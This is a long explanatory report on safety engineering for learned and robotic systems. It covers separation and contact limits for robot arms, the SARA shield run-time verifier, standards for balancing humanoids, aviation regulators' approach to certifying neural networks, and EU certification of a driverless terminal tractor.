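Like a car in traffic, a robot arm at a workbench must be able to stop before it hits someone whose movements it can't control. Factories usually surround the arm with a light curtain, a set of beams that stops the arm when a person crosses them. The arm rarely has to stop if people seldom come near, but one that shares a bench with a worker would stand still for most of the day. Current standards let the arm keep moving as long as it could still stop in time. A more exact proof of when it could stop therefore widens its operating envelope, with the same motors and the same people around it.

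### The protective separation distance

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes four ways for people and robots to share a workspace. In one, speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. ISO (2025) carried most of the specification into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot applications. A normative annex in that edition covers the separation distance, so an installation that uses this method must follow the annex to comply.

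The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can be validated as collaborative. An arm that is harmless carrying a box of tissues may be dangerous carrying a hot metal bolt. The operating limits therefore apply to the whole installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the task.

Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the specification's formula for the required distance:

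S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person can cover while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is the distance the robot covers while reacting, and S_s is its stopping distance. C allows for how far part of a body can enter the sensors' field before they detect it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the specification's constant value, while the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop at a constant deceleration, and the three allowances add up to 0.2 m. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m. The robot covers 0.1 m while reacting and 0.15 m while braking. Adding the allowances gives a required distance of 1.09 m, more than half of which comes from the person's movement.

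| Change to the example | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.09 m |
| Person moves at 2 m/s | 1.25 m |
| Robot takes 0.2 s to react | 1.35 m |
| Robot takes 0.5 s to stop, for example with a heavy load | 1.51 m |
| Robot moves at 0.5 m/s, with the same braking rate | 0.69 m |
| Robot moves at 0.25 m/s, with the same braking rate | 0.51 m |

Slowing the robot helps so much because it also shortens the time in which the person can keep approaching.

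### The cost of a cautious formula

The formula can also be solved for the robot's maximum speed. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, used a minimum distance of 0.25 m, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and braking at 2.5 m/s². With these values, a robot may approach a person at up to 1.4 m/s from 2 m away and 0.56 m/s from 1 m away, and it must be stationary at 0.49 m.

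In a 15,000-second simulation with recorded human movements, this rule held the robot to 15 per cent of its normal speed on average, and the robot completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task. Parma and colleagues then tried a controller that predicts the person's movement from their measured acceleration and lets the robot swerve around them. With this controller, the robot completed 994 laps but strayed far from its planned path. A second version, which limits how far the robot may stray, cut the average path error by 63 per cent.

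Part of this gain comes from assuming more about how the person will move. The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes, and the 0.25 m minimum distance is meant to cover any error. But a robot moving at 1 m/s takes 0.55 seconds to stop, and in that time a standing person who suddenly lunges at 1.6 m/s could cover up to 0.88 m. The cautious formula allows for this movement, but the prediction may not.

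Himmelsbach and colleagues suggest another way to save time, by requiring less distance from driverless carts than from people. They tested thermal cameras that could detect a person up to 4 m away. But clothing and helmets weaken the heat signal, and the robot would keep only the shorter cart distance from a person the camera missed.

### Limits on contact

Another method in the standard, power and force limiting, allows the robot to touch a person while moving if the contact stays below limits for pain and injury. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) combines energy limits from ISO with results from injury studies. The table converts some of these figures into speeds, assuming the robot strikes with an effective mass of 4.26 kg, the value at the contact point in one of the paper's tests.

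| Contact | Energy limit | Approximate speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface against the chest | 1.6 J | 0.87 m/s |
| Blunt surface against a hand | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Blunt surface against the face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Edge against a hand that can move away | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Edge against a clamped hand | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

The final draft of the 2025 standard also had a simpler option that treated any contact as safe if the robot moved slower than 0.25 m/s. At that speed, the 4.26 kg mass has 0.13 J of kinetic energy, slightly more than the limit for the face and over six times the limit for a hand clamped by an edge. Thumm and colleagues therefore argue that the simpler rule does not formally guarantee safety for every robot.

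Installers typically choose one constant speed, low enough for the worst possible collision at a workplace, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. This lengthens every work cycle, even when nobody is near. Software that determines in real time which contacts are possible could let the robot move faster for most of the day.

### A shield around the controller

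Thumm, Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich developed such software, which they call SARA shield. It sits between the robot and any controller, and works much like the fail-safe manoeuvres that Althoff's group developed for cars. In each control cycle, it does the following:

1. It plans one short step of motion towards the controller's chosen goal, followed by a braking manoeuvre along the same path.
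2. It computes reachable sets for each part of the person's body and each link of the arm, up to the moment when the arm would stand still.
3. If the sets of the person and the arm do not meet, the arm may take the step.
4. If they do meet, the software works out whether the arm could clamp the person, and compares the arm's kinetic energy with the limit for that kind of contact. If the energy is low enough, the arm may take the step.
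5. Otherwise the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The arm starts at rest and always has a verified stop available, so the guarantee holds for as long as it runs.

The software checks for clamping because an edge can injure a trapped hand at a much lower speed than a free hand. It can rule out clamping if the gap between a section of the robot arm and the table stays wider than the body part, or if that section is moving away from the table. If two hands might overlap, it compares the gap with their combined thickness.

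### Collisions with a learned controller

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, tested an earlier version of the shield that allows no contact while the arm is moving. They used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to teach a controller to move a simulated six-joint arm to a series of goals. A simulated person, animated from motion-capture data, walked up to the table and worked with a wrench. The controller chose a new action every 200 milliseconds, and the shield checked the motion every 4 milliseconds.

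With random goals, the unshielded controller caused a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of attempts, and the shielded one caused none. Both reached the goal in about 65 per cent of attempts. In about 10 per cent of the shielded attempts, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, which the researchers counted as safe. The other 25 per cent of shielded attempts ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

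In a second experiment, the person stood on the shortest path to the goal. The shielded controller learned to take a longer route, while the unshielded one never learned to get around the person and still collided in about a quarter of attempts late in training. A collision ended an attempt, so the shield probably helped the controller learn by letting attempts run longer.

### How much work the robot gets done

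The later study measured how much each safety method slows the robot. It used a scripted pick-and-place motion, not a learned controller. Six people each did five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stopped robot. The researchers then simulated how the robot would have moved around them. The table gives the share of its path that the robot completed, compared with a robot that had no safety system.

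| Method, with a blunt tool | Path completed | Provably safe under the study's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | No |
| Stop at the last safe moment, using reachable sets | 59.2% | Yes |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
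| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

At these average rates, work that takes a robot an hour without safeguards would take about 65 minutes with SARA shield and nearly 15 hours with the fixed zone. The tasks put the fixed zone at a disadvantage because they kept people inside the robot's workspace almost continuously.

Better analysis explains only part of the improvement. The fixed zone and the last-moment stop both keep the moving arm from touching anyone, so the rise from 6.8 to 59.2 per cent comes from calculating more precisely when the arm has to stop. The next rise, to 82.3 per cent, comes from a weaker safety property that permits gentle contact. Distinguishing clamping from other contacts adds the last ten points, again through better analysis. An employer who doesn't want moving robots to touch workers would be limited to 59.2 per cent.

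A real arm completed 93.7 per cent of the path with SARA shield and 55.9 per cent with the last-moment stop, close to the simulated results. The researchers also pressed the arm against a certified force-measuring device, using four tool shapes and settings for five body parts. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit.

### What the shield takes for granted

The 2022 study assumes that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s, and the 2024 study assumes 1.6 m/s, although both cite the same standard. A person reaching quickly to catch a falling object may exceed either speed. The 2024 study also assumes that people do not actively push themselves into harmful contact.

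The earlier version assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly. The later one allows for tracking error but needs a limit on its size. Both assume that the arm brakes as planned. If a heavy load makes it stop more slowly, the reachable sets end before the arm has stopped, and the check may approve an unsafe step.

The software also needs the person's position, with known limits on measurement error and delay. The experiments used a motion-tracking system, which few factories have. Certified sensors that track people are coming onto the market, according to Parma and colleagues. If a neural network locates people in camera images instead, the limit on its errors becomes an assumption that is hard to prove, as it was for TaxiNet.

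The shield limits only the first impact. If the arm traps someone, a separate system has to detect the contact and relieve the pressure. In the experiments, a force sensor on the arm's tool did this within 100 milliseconds.

### Controllers too large to verify

As with the F-16's ground collision system, the proof does not depend on the controller that the shield supervises, so it holds even if that controller is badly trained or changes every week.

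Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, can have billions of parameters, compared with 13,000 for each ACAS Xu network. Manganaris and colleagues observe that the growing complexity that makes such controllers useful also limits confidence in them. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the central question for factories is whether certified control layers can constrain what these models do.

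A shield prevents only the harm that its property describes. For instance, SARA shield would not stop a model from pouring acid into the wrong container. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for laboratories where AI plans the experiments, therefore adds limits on temperature, pressure and chemical compatibility. Like SARA shield's limits, these are enforced outside the model.

The controller can even make the shield's assumptions false. If a general-purpose robot picks up a knife, the energy limit for a clamped hand falls from 0.49 J for a blunt tool to 0.02 J for an edge. A shield still set for a blunt tool would let the arm move about five times too fast. The developer has to restrict what the robot may pick up, or set the shield for the sharpest object within reach.

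### Success rates and safety bounds

Suppose a humanoid robot packs parts on a production line with a success rate of 96 per cent. That rate measures the robot's usefulness but not its safety, because a failed attempt might mean a dropped part or an injured worker, and a successful one might include a near miss. At one attempt a minute, the robot would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, which may be tolerable for dropped parts but not for injuries.

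Controllers with similar success rates can differ greatly in safety. In Thumm and Althoff's first experiment, both controllers succeeded about 65 per cent of the time, but only one of them hit people. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) measures this gap between task success and safety in vision-language-action models. Even a direct count of injuries would give only a statistical guarantee. The shield's bound covers every attempt that meets its assumptions, but it does not guarantee that the robot will pack anything.

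### Why humanoids are harder to stop

The shield relies on a state the robot can safely stay in. For an arm fixed to a bench, that state is standing still. A humanoid needs active control to stay upright, so cutting its power can make it fall. If a 60 kg robot's centre of mass drops by 0.7 m, the fall releases about 410 J. Only part of this would reach a person underneath, but the limit for a blunt blow to the chest is 1.6 J.

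Stopping a walking robot safely may also take several steps. If the robot in the separation example needed one second to stop instead of 0.3 seconds, the required distance would grow from 1.09 to 2.56 m, not counting the space it could fall into. The fallback would be a balancing program, which needs power, working sensors and room for the robot's feet, rather than a simple brake. A developer would have to verify that program too, including what happens if someone bumps into the robot while it is stopping.

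### The standard for balancing robots

Most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still, as IEEE (2025) points out in a report on humanoids. This leaves a gap in factories, according to a proposal listed by the British standards body BSI. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that need active control to balance, and ISO 13482, which covers other kinds of robot, doesn't apply to industrial sites.

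ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that actively balance on legs or wheels, is meant to fill this gap. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as a committee draft open for consultation. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* shows that it is also planned as a European standard, which could later help manufacturers comply with EU machinery law.

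The draft covers only the robot itself. A second part will cover how companies install and use it. Both parts concern industrial robots, and the first excludes household robots and any workplace open to the public.

A draft guideline from China's industry ministry proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). 周 and 张 report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) that on 2 December 2026 the ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards, including mechanical and electrical safety requirements for humanoids. The consultation is about whether to start writing these standards, so their technical limits have not been set.

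## Aviation regulators and proofs about machine learning

Since 2011, aviation has had rules for using formal proofs about software. The rules assume that people write the software. Regulators are now working out how much weight to give a proof when a program learns its behaviour from data.

### What aviation already accepts

Most airborne software follows DO-178C, a standard that US and European regulators accept as a means of compliance (a way to show that a requirement is met). Developers assign each function a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down through D, where the effects are minor. They must provide more evidence for higher levels, much of it from testing.

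A supplement called DO-333 lets developers replace some of those tests with formal analysis. They must show that the method is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved, and justify the assumptions behind each analysis, such as limits on the input values. They still have to test the finished program on the aircraft's hardware. A tutorial from the PHM Society (2010), given while committees were drafting DO-178C, already lists assumptions among what developers would have to document under the new guidance, and "false hypotheses" among the errors it should help them avoid.

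NASA's DAIDALUS software predicts whether a drone will come too close to another aircraft and calculates which headings, speeds and altitudes would prevent this. NASA researchers verified its core algorithms with a theorem prover, and the standards body RTCA includes DAIDALUS as a reference implementation in DO-365, its performance standard for detect-and-avoid systems. Manufacturers may use a different algorithm, and those that adopt DAIDALUS must still show that their own sensors, software and aircraft perform well enough, because the proofs cover only the algorithms. Like the ACAS X proofs, they also assume that the other aircraft keeps its current speed and direction.

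### Why the software rules do not fit a trained network

DO-178C relies on tracing each part of a program to a requirement. For example, the collision-avoidance system TCAS must not give climb or descend instructions below 1,000 ft. An engineer writes this rule down, a programmer turns it into a line of code, and a tester runs that line. If no test runs a line, the tests are incomplete or a requirement is missing. Code without a requirement may make the program do something nobody asked for.

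A neural network trained to follow a rule has no single line of code that implements it, because the rule's effect is spread over thousands of weights. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, states that engineers cannot directly trace a trained model's low-level design to the functions it is meant to perform.

Test coverage is also a poor check on neural networks. The program that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so almost any input runs all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage. Full coverage therefore doesn't show whether the requirements or the training data have gaps.

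Formal verification can cover part of what testing misses, because it checks every input in a range instead of a sample. But a proof needs a written property to check, and for a learned function the training data often takes the place of detailed requirements. Damour and colleagues used the standard tables as the requirement for their hybrid ACAS Xu, but most learned functions have no such tables.

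### Proofs about a bearing-life estimator

In the ForMuLA project, which ended in 2023, the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, studied what proofs about machine learning could contribute. Their test case was a neural network that uses measurements of a mechanical bearing's condition over time to estimate how long the bearing will last in an aircraft. Ground staff use the estimate to plan maintenance.

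Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe how the Collins team turned the requirements into properties that a tool can check. Stability means that a small change in the measurements causes only a small change in the estimate. In general form, for a recorded input x, the property is

|network(x′) − network(x)| ≤ ε for every x′ within δ of x,

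where δ is the largest change in the measurements and ε the largest acceptable change in the estimate. Suppose the network predicts 200 hours of remaining life, δ is 5 per cent and ε is 20 hours. A proof then shows that no measurement error of up to 5 per cent can push the estimate below 180 hours or above 220.

The second property, monotonicity, restricts the direction in which the estimate can move when an input changes. For example, if a bearing's measurements show more wear, its predicted life should not get longer. This comes closer to describing what the estimator is for, and an engineer can write it down without knowing how many hours the bearing will actually last.

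Collins had already contributed the network to the annual verification competition in 2022, and Ladner and colleagues still included it in 2026. The competition's stability questions, which are labelled "robustness", alter between 2 and 16 inputs by 5 to 40 per cent. Its monotonicity questions shift the measurements by 5 to 20 per cent. The label can be confusing because Cofer uses "robustness" for how a network behaves near the edge of its operational design domain, and "stability" for how it behaves around the training points.

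The Collins team first ran a fast analysis, much like DeepPoly, to bound all the outputs the network could produce for the permitted changes. If the bounds were too loose to show whether a property held, the team ran simulations to search for an input that violated it. A property could end up proved, refuted or undecided.

### What the proofs left open

A useless estimator can have all these properties. A network that outputs "200 hours" for every bearing is stable, and it never predicts a longer life for a more worn bearing. The proofs therefore have to be combined with evidence of accuracy, which comes from comparing the network's estimates with the known lives of bearings.

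The proofs also leave gaps between the inputs they cover. Kirov and colleagues wanted stability everywhere, but checking the whole input range at once would have been too hard, so they checked it around each point in a test data set. Suppose two neighbouring test points have vibration readings of 1.0 and 1.2, and each proof covers changes of 5 per cent. Neither proof covers readings between 1.05 and 1.14. The researchers call their set of points representative, and leave a bound on the resulting error to future work.

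EASA concludes in its summary of the project that formal methods can assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, and so support a set of key certification objectives. The project used statistical methods for data quality. The summary gives no success rate. EASA considers scalability the main challenge and says more research is needed for models with many inputs.

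The objectives in EASA's guidance on machine learning include showing that the learning algorithm and the trained model are stable. EASA's announcement describes some formal methods as "efficient means of compliance" for such objectives. This judgement comes from a research report, which does not recommend a particular tool or approve any product.

The network in ForMuLA also cannot steer an aircraft. The properties are open-loop, so the team did not have to model how an aircraft responds. The estimate goes to people on the ground who have time to inspect the bearing. A bad estimate could still matter, since *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes such estimates as supporting flight preparation as well as maintenance.

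### The shape of the permitted inputs

A proof about a neural network needs a mathematical description of the inputs the network may receive. The usual method finds the smallest and largest value of each input in the training data and allows any combination of values within those ranges. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* (Liu), a Collins engineer objects that this method treats the inputs as independent, although aircraft measurements are often closely related.

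For example, suppose a bearing's temperature and vibration are each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the two readings always stay within 0.1 of each other. Taking the ranges separately gives a square with an area of 1, but the readings that can occur fill only a diagonal band with an area of 0.19. A verification tool may find a counterexample in the other 81 per cent of the square, such as a cold bearing that vibrates violently, and the developer may then restrict or redesign a network that works correctly for every reading that can occur. Liu argues that counterexamples outside the operational design domain are not meaningful for certification.

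Liu instead proposes using the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every recorded point. Current tools can work with this shape directly. In the example, it would exclude nearly all the impossible combinations.

The hull is tighter than separate ranges, which makes proofs easier but narrows what they cover. If a cooling fault heats the bearing without making it vibrate, the readings fall outside the hull just when the maintenance crew most needs a reliable estimate. The developer would need a monitor that detects this and withholds the estimate. The recorded data may also have missed a rare but normal combination of readings, which a proof over separate ranges might still have covered.

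### EASA's guidance

EASA set out its objectives in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people and systems that work together with them. EASA states that the paper is not yet definitive guidance, though the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects. The paper's examples include an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing.

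The central idea is learning assurance. Since nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, developers must instead show that they controlled the process that produced the network. They document how they collected and labelled the data, keep separate data for testing, and measure generalisation, which is how well the model performs on inputs it has not seen. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an objective for developers to provide numerical bounds on generalisation.

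The guidance separates the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of its learned part. For example, a camera-based landing aid might have a domain defined by runways and weather, while its network has one defined by image brightness and the apparent size of the runway. The developer has to show that the two domains correspond, because a proof about the network is stated in terms of the network's domain, while a pilot uses the system's. TaxiNet had no formula for this step.

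EASA also distinguishes between the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft. Developers must show that the conversion does not degrade the model's behaviour. If they later change the hardware or software that runs the model, they must analyse which evidence still holds. These requirements address the rounding problem described earlier.

This guidance includes formal methods as one possible way to meet an objective, alongside run-time monitors and automatic generation of test data. Another EASA research project, MLEAP, began in May 2022 and studied practical methods for checking data, generalisation and robustness. According to EASA, the project's three test cases were transcribing air traffic control speech, inspecting parts from images, and ACAS Xu.

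EASA (2026) released a third issue for comment in June 2026. It adds coverage of reinforcement learning and of systems that operate with little or no human supervision.

### The November 2025 proposal

EASA began to turn its guidance into regulation on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA presents it as a response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, it applies to AI that assists humans or teams with them, and to supervised and unsupervised learning. Reinforcement learning is to be covered later.

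In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains the approach behind the proposal. The developer declares an operational domain and supplies evidence that the system performs its function safely inside it. The regulator should ask where the domain's boundaries lie, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and borderline conditions. The evidence must include verification and robustness testing, and link to the aircraft's safety assessment. The paper does not single out formal proof.

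EASA also asks applicants how they will detect falling performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour once the system is in service. An onboard monitor built to ASTM F3269 must act within seconds, whereas this monitoring could show over months that real measurements have drifted away from the range a proof assumed. For the bearing estimator, a new lubricant that changes the usual relation between temperature and vibration would cause such a drift.

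The same paper has a rule of thumb that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if a separate process fully verifies its output, but does need it if people rely on the output without such a check. By this reasoning, a developer could probably use an AI system to write a proof, as long as an independent proof checker verified every step. The regulator would then focus on the checker and on whether the proved property was the right one.

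EASA's first proposal is general, and a second, planned for 2026, is supposed to apply it to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that comments on the first had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

### An industry standard still in draft

The industry's own standard is also late. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been preparing it since 2019. The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to sit between the existing standards for aircraft systems and those for software and hardware. A first SAE ballot in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft,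 with a new target of 31 December 2026.

The first issue will cover only models that are trained on labelled data and do not keep learning in service, and only at the lower assurance levels. EASA has set similar limits for the first applications it will accept.

| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | First applications to EASA | First issue of ED-324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Not accepted | Not covered |
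| B | Hazardous | Not accepted | Not covered |
| C | Major | Possible | Covered |
| D | Minor | Possible | Covered |

These limits exclude learned functions from the applications where a proof would be most valuable. At level D, a developer can often satisfy a regulator with tests, so an expensive proof adds little. Collision avoidance is far more critical, and current tools can verify its networks because they have few inputs. In 2023, Cofer proposed allowing simple networks up to level A if their inputs were a small number of sensor values with fixed ranges. The committee had not agreed on levels A and B when Bezzecchi and colleagues described its work.

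Regulators' caution is understandable, because the ACAS Xu prototype passed most of its open-loop checks but failed in closed-loop analysis. A rule that allowed networks at level A because a few properties had been proved would have to specify which properties are enough.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. A company with a new kind of system agrees with the FAA on suitable evidence and records the agreement in an "issue paper". The FAA intends to begin with less critical functions and with models that stop learning before they enter service.

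Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such case, a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces a calculation that takes a lot of computing power, as in the Airbus work on braking distance. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The evidence described does not include a formal proof, but the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can meet the requirements for several kinds of equipment.

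The FAA thinks ED-324 concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they install. It has named six characteristics that developers should turn into requirements for the finished system. The last column of the table describes what proofs like those in the earlier sections could add, and is not from the FAA.

| Characteristic | Meaning | What a proof could add |
|---|---|---|
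| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the data | Little, because it can be measured directly |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | Limits on the output for a stated range of inputs |
| Expected error | Typical error in use | Little, because it depends on how often each situation arises |
| Level of confidence | Statistical trust in an output | Little, for the same reason |
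| Sensitivity | Change in the output when an input changes | A guaranteed maximum, as in the stability proofs |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs | A check for gaps in a stated range, but not of the range itself |

Of the properties regulators ask about, sensitivity is the closest match to what a proof can show. A developer can test how much a network's output changes when some inputs are altered, but only a proof can rule out a larger jump in the output somewhere between the tested inputs. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks had such a jump when an intruder passed directly behind the drone.

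### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The FAA and NASA are also considering a more general route for software that existing standards do not fit. Instead of following a prescribed process, a developer would argue that the product has three "Overarching Properties":

- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely capture what the users need.
- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
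- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

The FAA-sponsored study *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies these properties to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Like TaxiNet, the system's networks estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The researchers treat the system as level A to see how the argument holds up when a failure could be catastrophic. Their report does not represent FAA policy.

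A formal proof fits most naturally under correctness. Paul and colleagues expect engineers to use written requirements to connect properties such as robustness and stability to the safety of the whole aircraft. They do not prescribe how to show that a network has these properties, so a proof is one option.

Innocuity is much harder. In ordinary software, an engineer can find code that no requirement calls for and examine what it does, but a network cannot be divided up in this way. Paul and colleagues therefore ask engineers to list every way in which the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, and to address each one with a requirement on the network or on the equipment that uses its output. They acknowledge that it is hard to prove mathematically that such a list is complete in real environments.

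One item on the list is an ordinary runway image that the network gets wrong. An input filter can reject images unlike the training data, but this image looks normal, and nothing inside the network reveals the error. The design therefore has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, each with its own perception system. The flight management system compares the three results and announces a failure if they all disagree.

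Comparing the three systems' outputs helps only if the systems make different mistakes. A long stretch of skid marks sent TaxiNet off the runway in simulation, and three networks trained on similar pictures might all misread the marks in the same direction. No alarm would sound, because their outputs would agree. The argument for the whole system depends on the networks' errors being independent, which a stability proof about each network would not establish.

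Other software processes the camera images before the network receives them. Paul and colleagues warn that if this software works differently in flight than it did during verification, the verified properties may no longer hold. They assume in their argument that the processing is identical, and leave verification of this to the conventional standards.

### No approval on a proof alone

Neither EASA nor the FAA approves a learned function on the basis of a formal proof alone. Both also want evidence about the data, the expected performance and the safety of the surrounding system. EASA adds human factors and monitoring in service to that list.

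Even Cofer's proposal for simple networks at level A makes proof optional. A developer would have to justify the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour, but could use formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. The developer would also need controlled data and a documented learning process.

A proof can still influence what the regulator permits. A developer that proves stability only for temperatures between −20 and 50 °C has a reason to declare that range as the operational domain and switch the function off outside it. But test results could support the same limit, and neither regulator requires the limit to come from a proof.

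### Learned functions in service

The public record does not show that any regulator has certified a learned function for use in flight. The FAA and Collins have agreed on how the altitude adviser can meet the requirements, but Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report an approved product.

Another early candidate was PilotEye, a system from the Swiss company Daedalean and the US manufacturer Avidyne that uses a neural network to spot objects in camera images. Daedalean expected PilotEye to become the first certified cockpit equipment with machine learning by the end of 2024 or early 2025, according to Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still wrote that EASA's first approvals were expected by the end of that year. EASA's September 2026 paper lists its guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved product.

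## Approval of driverless machines and road vehicles

In December 2026 the British company Oxa announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification group, had certified its driverless terminal tractor, a heavy vehicle that moves trailers around ports and freight yards. The tractor relies on AI for some of its safety functions. Aviation regulators have not yet approved a learned function for flight.

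### The certified tractor

*Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026) reports that the assessment covered the tractor's perception, collision avoidance and cybersecurity. TÜV SÜD says it had not previously certified a machine in which AI performs safety functions. Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) describes the certificate as evidence about one specified vehicle configuration. Oxa takes on the manufacturer's responsibility for the whole vehicle, including the parts it did not build.

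Oxa designed the tractor for ports, distribution centres and industrial yards. The published accounts give no maximum speed, load, weather limit or detection range. They also do not mention a formal proof, so it is unknown whether TÜV SÜD saw one. Each operator must still assess the risks at its own site, whatever limits the certificate contains. A yard where people walk between trailers may need a lower speed than the manufacturer allows.

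The first tractors are going to Dubai, outside the EU, for use by the joint venture SHIFFT. When Oxa launched the venture, it promised a first "scalable commercial deployment" before the end of 2027. The tractors therefore have no long service record to compare with the certificate.

Other driverless tractors came earlier. FERNRIDE (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had certified its tractor under the older Machinery Directive, and began moving to driverless operation at a terminal near Tallinn. TÜV SÜD described the work more modestly, as an assessment of a safety and cybersecurity concept that made further steps towards conformity possible. EVMagz reports a TÜV SÜD certificate for Embotech, whose tractors work in gated industrial sites. Oxa's case is new because AI has a role in keeping people safe.

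### When an independent body must assess the machine

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It excludes vehicles covered by the EU's approval law for road vehicles. It defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and could increase a risk if it fails. Stopping for a pedestrian is a safety function, while choosing the quickest route to a trailer normally isn't.

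Manufacturers of most machinery may assess their own products and declare that they comply. Manufacturers of products in the six categories listed in Part A of the regulation's first annex must use a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state. The European Parliament's summary of the law lists "safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" as one of the six. A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk.

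People disagree about what "self-evolving" means. Oxa's chief executive, Paul Newman, told Browning that machinery relying on machine learning for safety functions "can no longer be self-declared". But Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), from two German federal agencies and a research institute, argue in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* that the phrase covers only systems that keep learning in use. On their reading, a network that stops learning before sale falls outside Part A. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* takes a broader view, in which a model trained beforehand may count if it behaves adaptively in operation.

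For now, a manufacturer probably needs a notified body under either reading. Devices that detect people are in Part B of the annex, where a manufacturer may declare conformity without a notified body only if it fully applies a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the law recognises as a way to comply. As of April 2026, the European Commission had not published its first list of such standards for the new regulation. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, also found no explicit method in existing standards for using machine learning in safety-critical applications. If a suitable standard becomes available, makers of fixed networks could again assess their own products under the narrow reading.

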